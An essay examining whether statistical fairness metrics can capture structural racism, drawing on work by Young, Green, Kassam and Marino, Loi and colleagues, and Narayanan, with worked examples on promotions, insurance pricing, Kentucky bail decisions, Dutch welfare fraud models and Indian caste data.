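*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who must move because a developer is converting her building into condominiums. She works in a suburban mall, and the few flats near it are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings towards a car so that she can live farther away, and finds a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she can't pay, and she may become homeless. Nobody broke a rule, and nobody can trace her situation to one person's act. Young, a political theorist, calls it unjust because housing markets, planning and transport together produced it.

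Sandy is white, which shows that structural injustice need not be racial. It becomes structural racism when institutions together keep one race below another. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino 2022) takes this idea from the philosopher Charles Mills. He objected to defining racism as individual prejudice because that makes prejudice against white people and prejudice against Black people look like the same problem. For Mills, racism is a system of unequal power that people can sustain without holding racist beliefs.

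Public health researchers have tried to define structural racism precisely enough to measure it. *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It* (Dean and Thorpe, 2022) reserves the term for the ways several institutions interact to disadvantage a racial group, and calls racism within one type of institution "institutional".

Housing segregation involves individual, institutional and structural racism. A landlord who turns away Black tenants may be prejudiced. Redlining was institutional, because loan officers who followed the maps refused Black neighbourhoods whatever their own views. The effects then spread across institutions, which made the racism structural. Families who couldn't buy homes had less wealth to pass on, schools that relied on local property taxes had less money, and their graduates found worse jobs and built thinner credit files. A bank that now asks for collateral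 may have a sound business reason, as *The association between macro-level structural discrimination and alcohol outcomes* points out, but the requirement shuts out families whom earlier lenders kept from building wealth.

A statistical disparity alone does not amount to structural racism. For example, members of one group might live in separate areas because they arrived recently and settled near relatives. That separation would be structural racism only if institutions turned it into lasting disadvantage.

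Dean and Thorpe argue that segregation, the most common measure of structural racism, captures only institutional racism when researchers use it alone. They prefer indices that cover several institutions. One such index combines racial gaps in education, housing, employment, criminal justice and health care in each US county. In counties where the index was higher, Black adults had a higher body mass index and white adults a lower one. Such an index can show that the gaps occur together and that the races fare differently, but not that one gap causes another.

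### The argument in premises

The case against parity measures runs roughly as follows:

1. Racism is partly a matter of how institutions together keep a racial hierarchy in place.
2. Using an algorithm is therefore racially discriminatory if it adds to that hierarchy.
3. A parity metric compares people within a single decision process.
4. A decision process can meet the metric while the hierarchy deepens, or violate it while the hierarchy shrinks.
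5. So meeting a parity metric is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding racial discrimination.

Kassam and Marino defend a version of this argument. They call the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms people marginalised by racism in ways that add to racial stratification. This "social impact" definition is deliberately asymmetrical. A hiring model that marked down white Americans for no good reason might be unfair, but it would not be racially discriminatory by this definition.

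### Two scenarios, and one in numbers

Kasy offers two scenarios in which judging a system by bias and judging it by its effect on inequality lead to opposite conclusions. In one, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because the algorithm predicts that she is more likely to have children and he is more likely to look after elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profits as intended. In the other, a university accepts lower predicted grades from minority applicants to partly make up for their past under-representation. An auditor finds this system biased because it treats a white applicant, John, differently from others with the same predicted grades.

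In the first scenario, suppose the company has 1,000 Black employees earning $48,000 on average and 1,000 white employees earning $50,000. A promotion is worth $10,000 a year. Promoting 200 of the Black employees and 400 of the white employees would add to profits, and the company predicts perfectly which ones. Each policy below promotes all 600 of these employees, and the last two also promote some other Black employees. A false positive is someone who is promoted but doesn't add to profits.

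| Policy | Black employees promoted | White employees promoted | False positive rate, Black / white | Positive predictive value, Black / white | Pay gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable promotions only | 200 | 400 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | $4,000 |
| Equal shares of each race | 400 | 400 | 25% / 0% | 50% / 100% | $2,000 |
| A larger share of Black employees | 500 | 400 | 37.5% / 0% | 40% / 100% | $1,000 |

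The first policy makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, yet it doubles the original $2,000 pay gap. It violates statistical parity, so checking that measure would have revealed a problem. But promoting equal shares of Black and white employees only keeps the gap at $2,000. To shrink it, the company has to promote a larger share of its Black employees than of its white ones, which violates all three measures.

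Statistical parity can also hold while inequality grows. Suppose a court jails 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. If jail does more damage in Black communities, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues, jailing both groups at the same rate will increase inequality between them.

### Insurance prices and social impact

Kassam and Marino apply their definition to car insurers that use credit scores to set premiums. Poorer drivers tend to claim more often, partly because they can't afford to cover small losses themselves, and Black Americans are poorer on average. Insurers call a premium "actuarially fair" if it matches a customer's expected claims. Kassam and Marino think using credit reports is wrong on the face of it, even if the predictions are right, because higher premiums make poor people poorer.

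A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers, all Black or white. The 300 with poor credit each cost it $1,200 a year in claims on average, and the other 700 cost $800. Of the Black customers, 150 have poor credit and 70 have good credit. If the insurer charges each customer the average cost for their credit group, Black customers pay $1,073 on average and white customers pay $877. A single price of $920 would save Black customers $153 on average and cost white customers $43 more. It would reduce racial inequality but fail a calibration check, because it would no longer match each race's average claims.

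The single price would reduce the average gap between races, but it wouldn't help every Black customer or hurt every white one. The 150 white customers with poor credit would each save $280, while the 70 Black customers with good credit would each pay $120 more.

The social impact approach supports Huq's proposal to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects than for white ones, because wrongful punishment does more harm in communities that the criminal justice system has already damaged. Hellman objected, as in her exam example, that benefits to other members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to the people being scored. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in antiracism. Their reply is coherent, but it weakens their case against fairness metrics, because a metric that leaves out racial hierarchy may still measure fairness well if reducing that hierarchy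 is a separate goal.

### Reform before and after the decision

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) distinguishes formal from substantive fairness. A formal approach checks whether a decision gives the same treatment to people who are alike in the relevant ways when it is made. A substantive approach also considers the social hierarchies that made people different beforehand and how the decision affects them afterwards.

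Green's main example is a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It would satisfy both sides' measures in the COMPAS dispute, but judges who followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones. Green argues that, apart from any bias in arrest records, past and present discrimination created conditions in which Black Americans are more likely to commit crimes. Being jailed before trial makes a conviction more likely and a later job harder to get, so an accurate tool could make the inequality worse.

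Green recommends changing what happens before and after the decision. Beforehand, governments can reduce differences in risk by improving access to education, welfare and housing, and can decriminalise some behaviour. Afterwards, courts can detain fewer people or offer high-risk defendants support. Green applies the same reasoning to college admissions, where more equal schooling would narrow the gap between applicants, and better careers for people without degrees would make rejection less harmful.

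Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility theorems. If the reforms equalised base rates, the mathematical conflict would disappear. Offering support instead of jail would not remove the conflict but would make it less important. Until the reforms succeed, a court that uses an imperfect tool still has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values.

### Accurate evidence with an unjust history

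Green's error-free tool shows that problems can remain even when records are unbiased. Suppose past discrimination left Alicia's family without savings. A lender that refuses her a loan because the family has no savings uses the result of that injustice as a reason to disadvantage her further. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and she objects to it even if the prediction is accurate and the lender played no part in the original discrimination.

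In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti argue that this idea covers too much, and compare two police systems to show why. One is a predictive policing system that relies on past crime records. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city and, when someone reports a violent crime, searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

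In a hypothetical city, a minority district has 60 violent crimes a month and a white district of the same size has 20. The difference results from redlining, poor schools and lack of work. Either system might send three-quarters of its patrols to the minority district, where innocent residents would face more stops and mistakes, so both systems would compound the earlier injustice. But many people would find the predictive system more troubling, and Loi and colleagues want to explain why.

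They propose a counterfactual test of the evidence. They first identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and check whether it is part of a structural injustice. If it is, they ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without that injustice. The crime records fail this test because in a just version of the city, with perhaps 20 crimes in each district, a district's past crime rate would not help to predict where the next crime will occur. The camera evidence passes because footage of a robbery would still show where it took place.

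Evidence that fails may still be usable. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but they count its failure as a further reason to use it to help people. For example, a city could respond to the same crime records by improving street lighting or offering mediation between neighbours.

The test avoids the modularity problem because the analyst imagines a world without an unjust policy, such as redlining, and does not have to imagine changing anyone's race. The analyst still has to judge what that world would be like, but Loi and colleagues think reasonable confidence is enough. The test also allows some predictions. Pickpockets would work in crowded stations even in a just society, so police may use past thefts there to plan patrols.

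The test gives less satisfying answers elsewhere. On their account, a postcode fails as a predictor of creditworthiness because it carries information about segregation and unequal wealth. Income probably passes, since people with little money would struggle to repay large loans in any society. A lender could therefore drop postcodes, keep income, and still refuse many of the same families that discrimination had made poor, because the test checks whether the link between income and default depends on injustice, not whether injustice caused the low income.

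Loi and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with diabetes, and unequal access to good food and preventive care has made diabetes more common in a marginalised group. They argue that a hospital may use diabetes to decide who gets the drug, because the biological link would exist even in a just world. They accept that this compounds injustice, but note that no support at the point of treatment would make the drug work better. If patients instead did badly because they couldn't travel to appointments, the evidence would fail the test, and the hospital could arrange transport. The contrast is useful, but much of it comes from what the hospital can fix, not from whether the evidence depends on injustice.

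The test as stated is yes or no, but a judge considering a criminal record would need to know how much to reduce its weight. Suppose a past conviction raises a person's chance of rearrest from 20% to 50% today, but would raise it only from 20% to 30% in a just society. The record would still be informative in that society, though much less so.

The distinction between punishing and helping can also be unclear. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that residents may see police officers as helpful neighbours or as an outside force, depending on how the officers behave. Using the same prediction could therefore be acceptable for one kind of patrol and questionable for another.

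### What defenders of metrics can reply

A defender of fairness metrics can accept most of these examples. Equalized odds compares two error rates across groups, and it can do that correctly even if the schools are unequal. It was not designed to measure justice in a whole society. Structural critics also depend on comparisons between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with the health-cost software by comparing how sick Black and white patients were at the same score.

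This is a good reply to anyone who calls the metrics useless. Green doesn't, and reserves formal methods for cases where a disparity doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't worsen one. The reply is weaker when governments treat a passed test as permission to use a tool. Green notes that debates about adopting algorithms in courts and child welfare often depend on fairness tests. Participants in those debates are using a metric to help decide whether to adopt an algorithm, which is a larger question than the metric can settle.

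Another objection is that social impact is hard to predict. For example, a model that underestimates Black borrowers' risk gives them cheaper credit, which might help them build wealth or leave them with too much debt. Someone applying Kassam and Marino's definition would need to know which effect was larger, and over how many years. Courts that adopted risk tools did not get the increase in releases that reformers expected, partly because of how judges responded to the scores.

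Kasy describes one way to estimate such effects. An analyst uses past decisions to estimate how a promotion changes the welfare of employees with particular features, then calculates how welfare would be distributed under a different promotion rule. The method requires data on similar employees who received different decisions, which a strict algorithm may not produce. It also assumes that promoting one employee doesn't affect anyone else, which is a serious limitation here because structural racism works largely through effects that spread between people and institutions. The analyst must also decide how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one.

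Green suggests running experiments before a court adopts a tool, to see how people use its advice. Such experiments could reveal that judges override the advice more often for Black defendants, but not what ten years of using the tool would do to a neighbourhood. Green concedes that the substantive approach offers no precise roadmap, and argues that no single roadmap could work everywhere because politics and institutions differ.

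A model's effect on racial hierarchy may be a better standard than parity, but it is harder to check. A developer can calculate false positive rates before releasing a model, and an outsider with the data can verify them. Under the hierarchy standard, a company can more easily defend a harmful product by predicting benefits that nobody can yet measure. This is a practical reason to keep parity metrics even if they leave out much of what matters.

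Critics can also ask who gave designers the authority to redistribute. The single insurance price would move a net $33,600 a year from white to Black customers. An engineer at the insurer has no obvious right to make that choice, and shareholders may object if customers with good credit leave for cheaper rivals. Kassam and Marino reply that many companies have publicly endorsed antiracist values, and that managers must act morally even when it reduces profits. The first point is weak because a company's public statement doesn't commit its customers to paying more. The second assumes that morality requires the transfer, which the critics dispute.

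Green has a better answer, which is to make more of these decisions democratically, including whether to use an algorithm at all, and to give disadvantaged communities a significant voice. A law banning credit-based pricing for every insurer would have a democratic mandate that an engineer lacks, and customers couldn't avoid it by switching companies. Voters might refuse to pass it. But the need for a mandate doesn't automatically favour existing practice, because insurers didn't need a vote to start using credit scores.

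### Adding neighbourhoods to fairness measures

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) want to extend the mathematics to cover structural injustice. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, they propose measuring "social determinants", which are features of a place, institution or policy, such as school funding per pupil. Social forces must explain much of a feature's variation, and the area's boundaries must not depend on the residents' characteristics. Under this definition, a postcode is only a label. The researchers point out that a government can improve the school funding in a postcode but not the postcode itself.

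Tang and colleagues propose a measure, social determinant parity, that would compare outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services. It could reveal problems that comparisons by race miss. In one US health system, white women from poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later on average than white women from rich areas. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 screenings of women in poor areas. Applying the age pattern from rich areas raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461. They do not claim the simulation shows what caused the delays.

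Tang and colleagues also use a model of college admissions to examine racial quotas. A quota reserves places for minority applicants but not for white students from the same underfunded schools, who then compete with white students from rich areas for fewer unreserved places. The model assumes that applicants from the same region are equally well prepared on average, whatever their race. They acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within schools.

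This is a good reason to measure neighbourhood conditions alongside race, but not to replace race with them. A comparison based only on area could miss discrimination against Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods. Social determinant parity is also still a parity measure, so a health system could satisfy it by delaying screening in rich areas to match poor ones. The measure lets an auditor compare more kinds of groups, but it doesn't show how housing, schools and health care reinforce each other.

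*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) extends the tools to networks and rankings. Recommendation software can give more visibility to people who are already well connected, even if each prediction looks reasonable by itself. This could be one way racial inequality grows, but "structural" in the paper refers to connections between people or positions in a ranking, not to a racial hierarchy.

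### Algorithms for repair

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed "algorithmic reparation" in 2021. A reparative algorithm would help make up for past injustice instead of trying to be neutral between groups. The third promotion policy in the table is a simple version, since it gives Black employees more promotions than equal treatment would. Green notes that such proposals would give up the requirement that a score mean the same risk for every group, and that US anti-discrimination law would generally forbid them.

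A few existing policies come close to repair. One US policy explicitly used race to credit Black kidney patients with lost waiting time. It was easier to design than reparation for redlining would be, because a single equation had caused the delay and medical records often showed how much time each patient had lost. Alicia's lender has no comparable record of what her family lost to housing discrimination, and it can't infer this from her race alone.

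Algorithms can sometimes help repair the harms of racism without using race as an input. Several US states use them to clear old criminal records faster, which Green expects to help minority and low-income people most. A programme like this avoids much of the legal difficulty, and it can help people like Sandy whose disadvantage has nothing to do with race. But it is less precise, because it will miss many people whom racism has harmed.

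### The disputed premise

Few people dispute that parity metrics compare people within one decision process. The promotion and insurance examples show that such a metric can be met while racial inequality grows, or violated while inequality shrinks. Many defenders of metrics also accept that institutions together keep a racial hierarchy in place. The disagreement is mainly about whether using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it adds to that hierarchy.

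Someone can take structural racism seriously and still reject this premise. Young distinguishes liability for a harm, which requires tracing it to particular people's actions, from political responsibility for structural injustice, which people can share even when no such tracing is possible. On her view, a lender that applied the same standard to everyone might not be at fault for refusing Alicia, but could still share a responsibility to change the conditions that led to her refusal. Kassam and Marino also favour collective responsibility over individual blame, so they may agree with such a critic about what the lender should do. They would still disagree about whether the lender had discriminated, which matters because a finding of discrimination can lead to penalties against it.

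## How the meaning of a measure changes with place and use

Structural critics object that a fairness metric leaves out most of society. A metric for a model's output also leaves out most of the institution that uses the model, including the judge who reads a score, the official who follows up on a flag, and what happens afterwards to the person scored or flagged. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that "Is the algorithm fair?" is therefore the wrong question.

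### The category-error argument

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, distinguishes two ways to understand the question of whether an algorithm is fair. It could be about the model's statistical properties, such as its error rates. An auditor can answer that question, but Narayanan thinks the answer has only a "tenuous bearing" on who comes to harm. It could also be about the whole decision-making system, which nobody can assess by examining the model alone. The category error is to treat an answer about the model as an answer about the system.

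Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that used left-handed people to explain discrimination, so this criticism comes from inside the field. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still have used it to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they might commit later, and people could still object to that. Similarly, vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the same candidate a much higher score. A tool like that could pass every racial comparison and still be useless. Employers also use such tools mainly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, a pattern that no audit of a single tool would reveal.

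He would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the people who set an institution's goals, the rules or models that turn those goals into policy, and the front-line staff who apply the policy to individuals. Officials in an ordinary bureaucracy can leave their goals vague and work them out by choosing between actual policies, but building a model requires an explicit target from the start. The person who picks that target may be an engineer without the authority to do so.

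It makes sense to ask whether a score is less accurate for Black defendants, even if the answer doesn't settle whether the court is fair, so "category error" seems too strong. How much the answer can mislead depends on how much people change the results between the score and the decision. At the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited, software made the decisions alone, so the model's properties were close to the system's. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied changed the racial mix of the care programme only slightly, while judges in Kentucky changed the results much more.

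### Kentucky's judges

Court staff in Kentucky scored each arrested person on a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had another case pending. Totals ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from anyone who scored below 14, though judges could ignore it.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 142,000 cases from a period when the checklist stayed the same. The study compared people who scored below 14 with people who scored higher, before and after the law, so that changes affecting everyone would cancel out. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to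 avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

One explanation is that judges treated the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright's later analysis suggests that this explains only a small part of the racial difference, which shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows each judge to respond to the law differently. Most of the difference arose because judges with mainly white defendants followed the recommendation more often. Stevenson's own 2018 study, which Narayanan quotes, also found that release increased by similar amounts for Black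 and white defendants in the same county.

Suppose 30% of low-scoring defendants avoid money bail in each of two counties, one rural and one urban, before the law. After the law, the share rises to 50% in the rural county and 34% in the urban one, and judges in neither county treat defendants differently by race.

| Avoid money bail after the law | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
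| Rural county | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Urban county | 102 of 300 (34%) | 102 of 300 (34%) |
| Both counties | 552 of 1,200 (46%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |

The law creates an eight-point racial gap across the two counties, although there is no gap within either.

Why the judges differed is less clear. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects an elected judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges may feel less protected in racially mixed places. But the link with defendants' race is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural, so the data can't separate racial politics from other differences between rural and non-rural counties.

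This is strong evidence for Narayanan's view. The checklist was the same before and after June 2011, so an audit of its scores would not have shown the gap that opened in bail decisions. Scores can even reverse a disparity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the chance of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

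### The New York bail simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on New York City court records to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, without giving it anyone's race or ethnicity. They call this outcome "crime", although in their main analysis it means a missed court date. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants missed court. In the simulation, letting the model choose which defendants to release, while releasing the same number, would have reduced missed appearances by 24.7%. Alternatively, using the model could have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without changing the number of missed appearances.

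Such gains are possible while reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail, as the paper's abstract states, but the reduction isn't automatic. With the release rate unchanged, 90.1% of the people the model would jail were from racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% under the judges. The percentage fell only when the researchers ranked defendants separately by race and capped the number from each group. The caps increased missed appearances only slightly, but a court would have to choose to impose them and use race to do so.

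Cutting the jail population would help many minority defendants even without caps. If about 90% of those in jail were still Black or Hispanic, the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail would fall from about 238 to 139 for every 1,000 defendants. A measure of racial shares would not show this improvement.

Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed court, so the researchers estimated this from similar people whom judges had released. They then tested a worst case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even then, the simulated gains were still 58% of the original drop in missed appearances and 44% of the original drop in jailing.

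The simulation also assumes that judges always obey the model, which Kentucky's judges did not. Forcing them to obey might not be the best answer either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Designers also have to anticipate biased users, and *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) describes cases in which such users alter the usual trade-offs in designing a model. For example, a judge who knows that a score ignores race might privately adjust for race, so a race-blind score could still lead to biased bail decisions.

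### What happens to someone who is flagged

Even if staff follow a model exactly, the same error can do very different things to people.

| What a flag leads to | Someone flagged wrongly | Someone missed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | Loses their liberty, and perhaps a job | Goes free and may harm someone |
| Refusal of a loan | Pays more elsewhere or goes without | Gets a loan they can't repay |
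| A fraud investigation | Faces suspicion and may lose income | Keeps money they weren't owed |
| Extra medical care | Gets care that others needed more | Goes without care they need |

In Broward County, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. If a high-risk flag leads to jail, these errors disadvantage Black defendants, because those who would not reoffend are flagged more often. If the county instead used the flags to offer job training that helps people stay out of trouble, the same error rates would disadvantage white defendants, because those who needed the training would miss out more often.

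The size of the harm matters as well as its direction. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people that dangerous. If Stevenson and Mayson are right, a court that equalised its error rates would still jail too many people of every race.

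### Fairness fixes for a college's warning system

Even within one institution, it can be unclear whether a flag helps or harms someone. Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will not finish their courses, so that advisers can contact them. A flagged student may get useful help, or may feel that the college has given up on her. The vendor usually controls the model, so a college that finds a disparity can do little except adjust the results.

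In *Fairness Theatre* (September 2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues tested six ways of doing this, using the records of 168,550 students from a college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as sealed. They then checked the adjusted predictions on 42,138 students whose records were not used to train it. They compared students by age, gender and residency but not race, so the study is not evidence about racial gaps.

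The table shows the effect of two fixes on gender gaps. Students are "successful" if they completed their programme in the time allowed and "struggling" if they did not.

| | Struggling women missed | Struggling men missed | Successful women flagged | Successful men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Fix aimed at equal opportunity | 83.7% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
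| Fix aimed at statistical parity | 12.1% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

The adjustment for equal opportunity predicted success for nearly everyone. This almost eliminated the gap in how often successful women and men were correctly predicted to succeed, but advisers would have missed far more of the students who needed them. The adjustment for statistical parity flagged about half of each group. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the metrics on a college's dashboard while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse.

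Two other fixes assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. For residency, they treated international students as disadvantaged and predicted success for more of them. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. One of the fixes changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students who were missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

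The study describes this as favouring a group that was already ahead, which makes sense if a flag is mainly a stigma. If a flag is mainly an offer of help, struggling international students were already worse off than struggling domestic students, 43.8% of whom the model missed, and the fix took still more help away from the international students. To know which description is right, the college would have to find out what happens when advisers contact students.

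The exact figures may not apply to a commercial system, because the researchers used a stand-in model and wrote their own versions of the fixes, including the rule about group size. When they changed that rule to favour the group with fewer predicted successes, one fix narrowed the residency gap from 16.1 to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students. The other fix made no changes.

### Dutch benefits and Amsterdam's experiment

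During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded large repayments. It selected applications for checking with a risk model that considered, among other things, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The cabinet resigned over the false accusations in January 2021. Narayanan uses the case to illustrate a lack of procedural protections, because agencies using such systems often accuse people on the basis of flawed data and give them no chance to appeal. Equal rates of false accusation for Dutch and foreign parents would have removed one injustice, but innocent families would still have faced ruinous bills.

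Rotterdam told the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the bias in Rotterdam's model fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas, and that the city could have foreseen this by examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare before using it.

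Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, the city analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city also consulted stakeholders and chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score.

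*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, an article by a technology speaker, says that Amsterdam's model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more, but in the pilot on real applications the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports that bias against women remained in the pilot. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, and stopped using it after the pilot ended in 2023.

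The choice of groups limits what such a test can show. Dutch records distinguish people by nationality and country of birth, while the US debate relies on racial categories. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12% of foreign nationals. Among 10,000 Dutch nationals, it wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 with no recent migrant ancestry and 30% of the 1,000 whose parents came from Morocco. The average for Dutch nationals is also 12%, so a comparison by nationality shows no gap, even though the model wrongly flags Moroccan-Dutch citizens three times as often as other Dutch citizens.

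### Caste and missing data in India

Choosing groups is harder in India, where caste and religion shape people's opportunities at least as much as the categories in US audits do. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, draws on interviews with 36 researchers and activists to argue that methods designed for Western countries rest on assumptions that often fail in India.

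One assumption behind fairness metrics is that each record describes one person. Many Indian women share a phone with relatives, so a lender that scores people by their phone use may be judging a whole household. Other people have no phone or internet access and leave no record. A lender could report equal error rates for men and women among its applicants even if most of the poorest women could not apply.

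Auditors also lack basic figures on caste. The Indian census has not published a full count of castes since 1931, although the government plans to include one in the next census. Surnames are an unreliable guide to caste, since many people drop or change names that reveal it. The US method of inferring race from surnames and addresses would therefore need new data and new accuracy tests before auditors could use it for caste.

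The law also changes what a metric means. India's constitution allows the state to reserve government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes. A developer there may be following the law by adjusting a selection model to meet such a quota, but US law bars employers from adjusting test scores by race.

Newer work on language models shows the danger of using a test unchanged in another country. For *Indian-BhED* (2023), Khandelwal and colleagues wrote sentences containing Indian stereotypes about caste and religion, wrote versions that reversed the stereotypes, and checked which versions models preferred. Most of the models they tested showed stronger stereotypes about caste and religion than about race and gender, which Western tests commonly cover. A developer who ran only the Western tests could wrongly conclude that a model was ready for use in India.

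### The case for a common measure

If every court, college and city decided for itself which groups to compare and which errors to count, each could choose the ones that made it look best. A common metric, even a crude one, lets outsiders compare institutions and notice when one gets worse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that ambiguous human decisions make discrimination hard to detect, and that algorithms could make it easier to detect if the law required the right safeguards. Narayanan's own evidence partly supports them, since researchers could show what happened in Kentucky only by comparing Black and white defendants with the same scores.

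Amsterdam's experience also supports this reply. Through simple comparisons between groups, the city learned that its model was biased, and later that its correction had not worked. Rotterdam had no such warning because it never ran the test. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants, so people outside the city could examine them.

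Companies can also use a common metric to make bad systems look acceptable. Narayanan points out that hiring vendors have used bias audits for publicity while avoiding tests of whether their products work. He admits that it is hard to know whether modest fairness reforms delay deeper ones, so this is a reason to keep measuring disparities but require more kinds of evidence as well.

A common metric is easier to justify for reporting than for setting targets. Suppose a national law required every city to keep the gap in wrongful fraud flags below five percentage points. In one city, a flag might lead to a letter asking for a payslip, while in another it might stop a family's benefits for three months. Both cities could comply, but the same gap would do far more harm in the second.

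A regulator could instead require every institution to report the same kinds of facts: both its scores and its final decisions, the error rates for groups that face discrimination locally, and what happens to people after they are flagged. Comparisons between countries would be rough, but people could still track one institution over time. In Kentucky, monthly figures on money bail by race, score and county could have revealed the growing gap soon after the law changed. They would also have drawn attention to the counties where judges were not following the recommendation.
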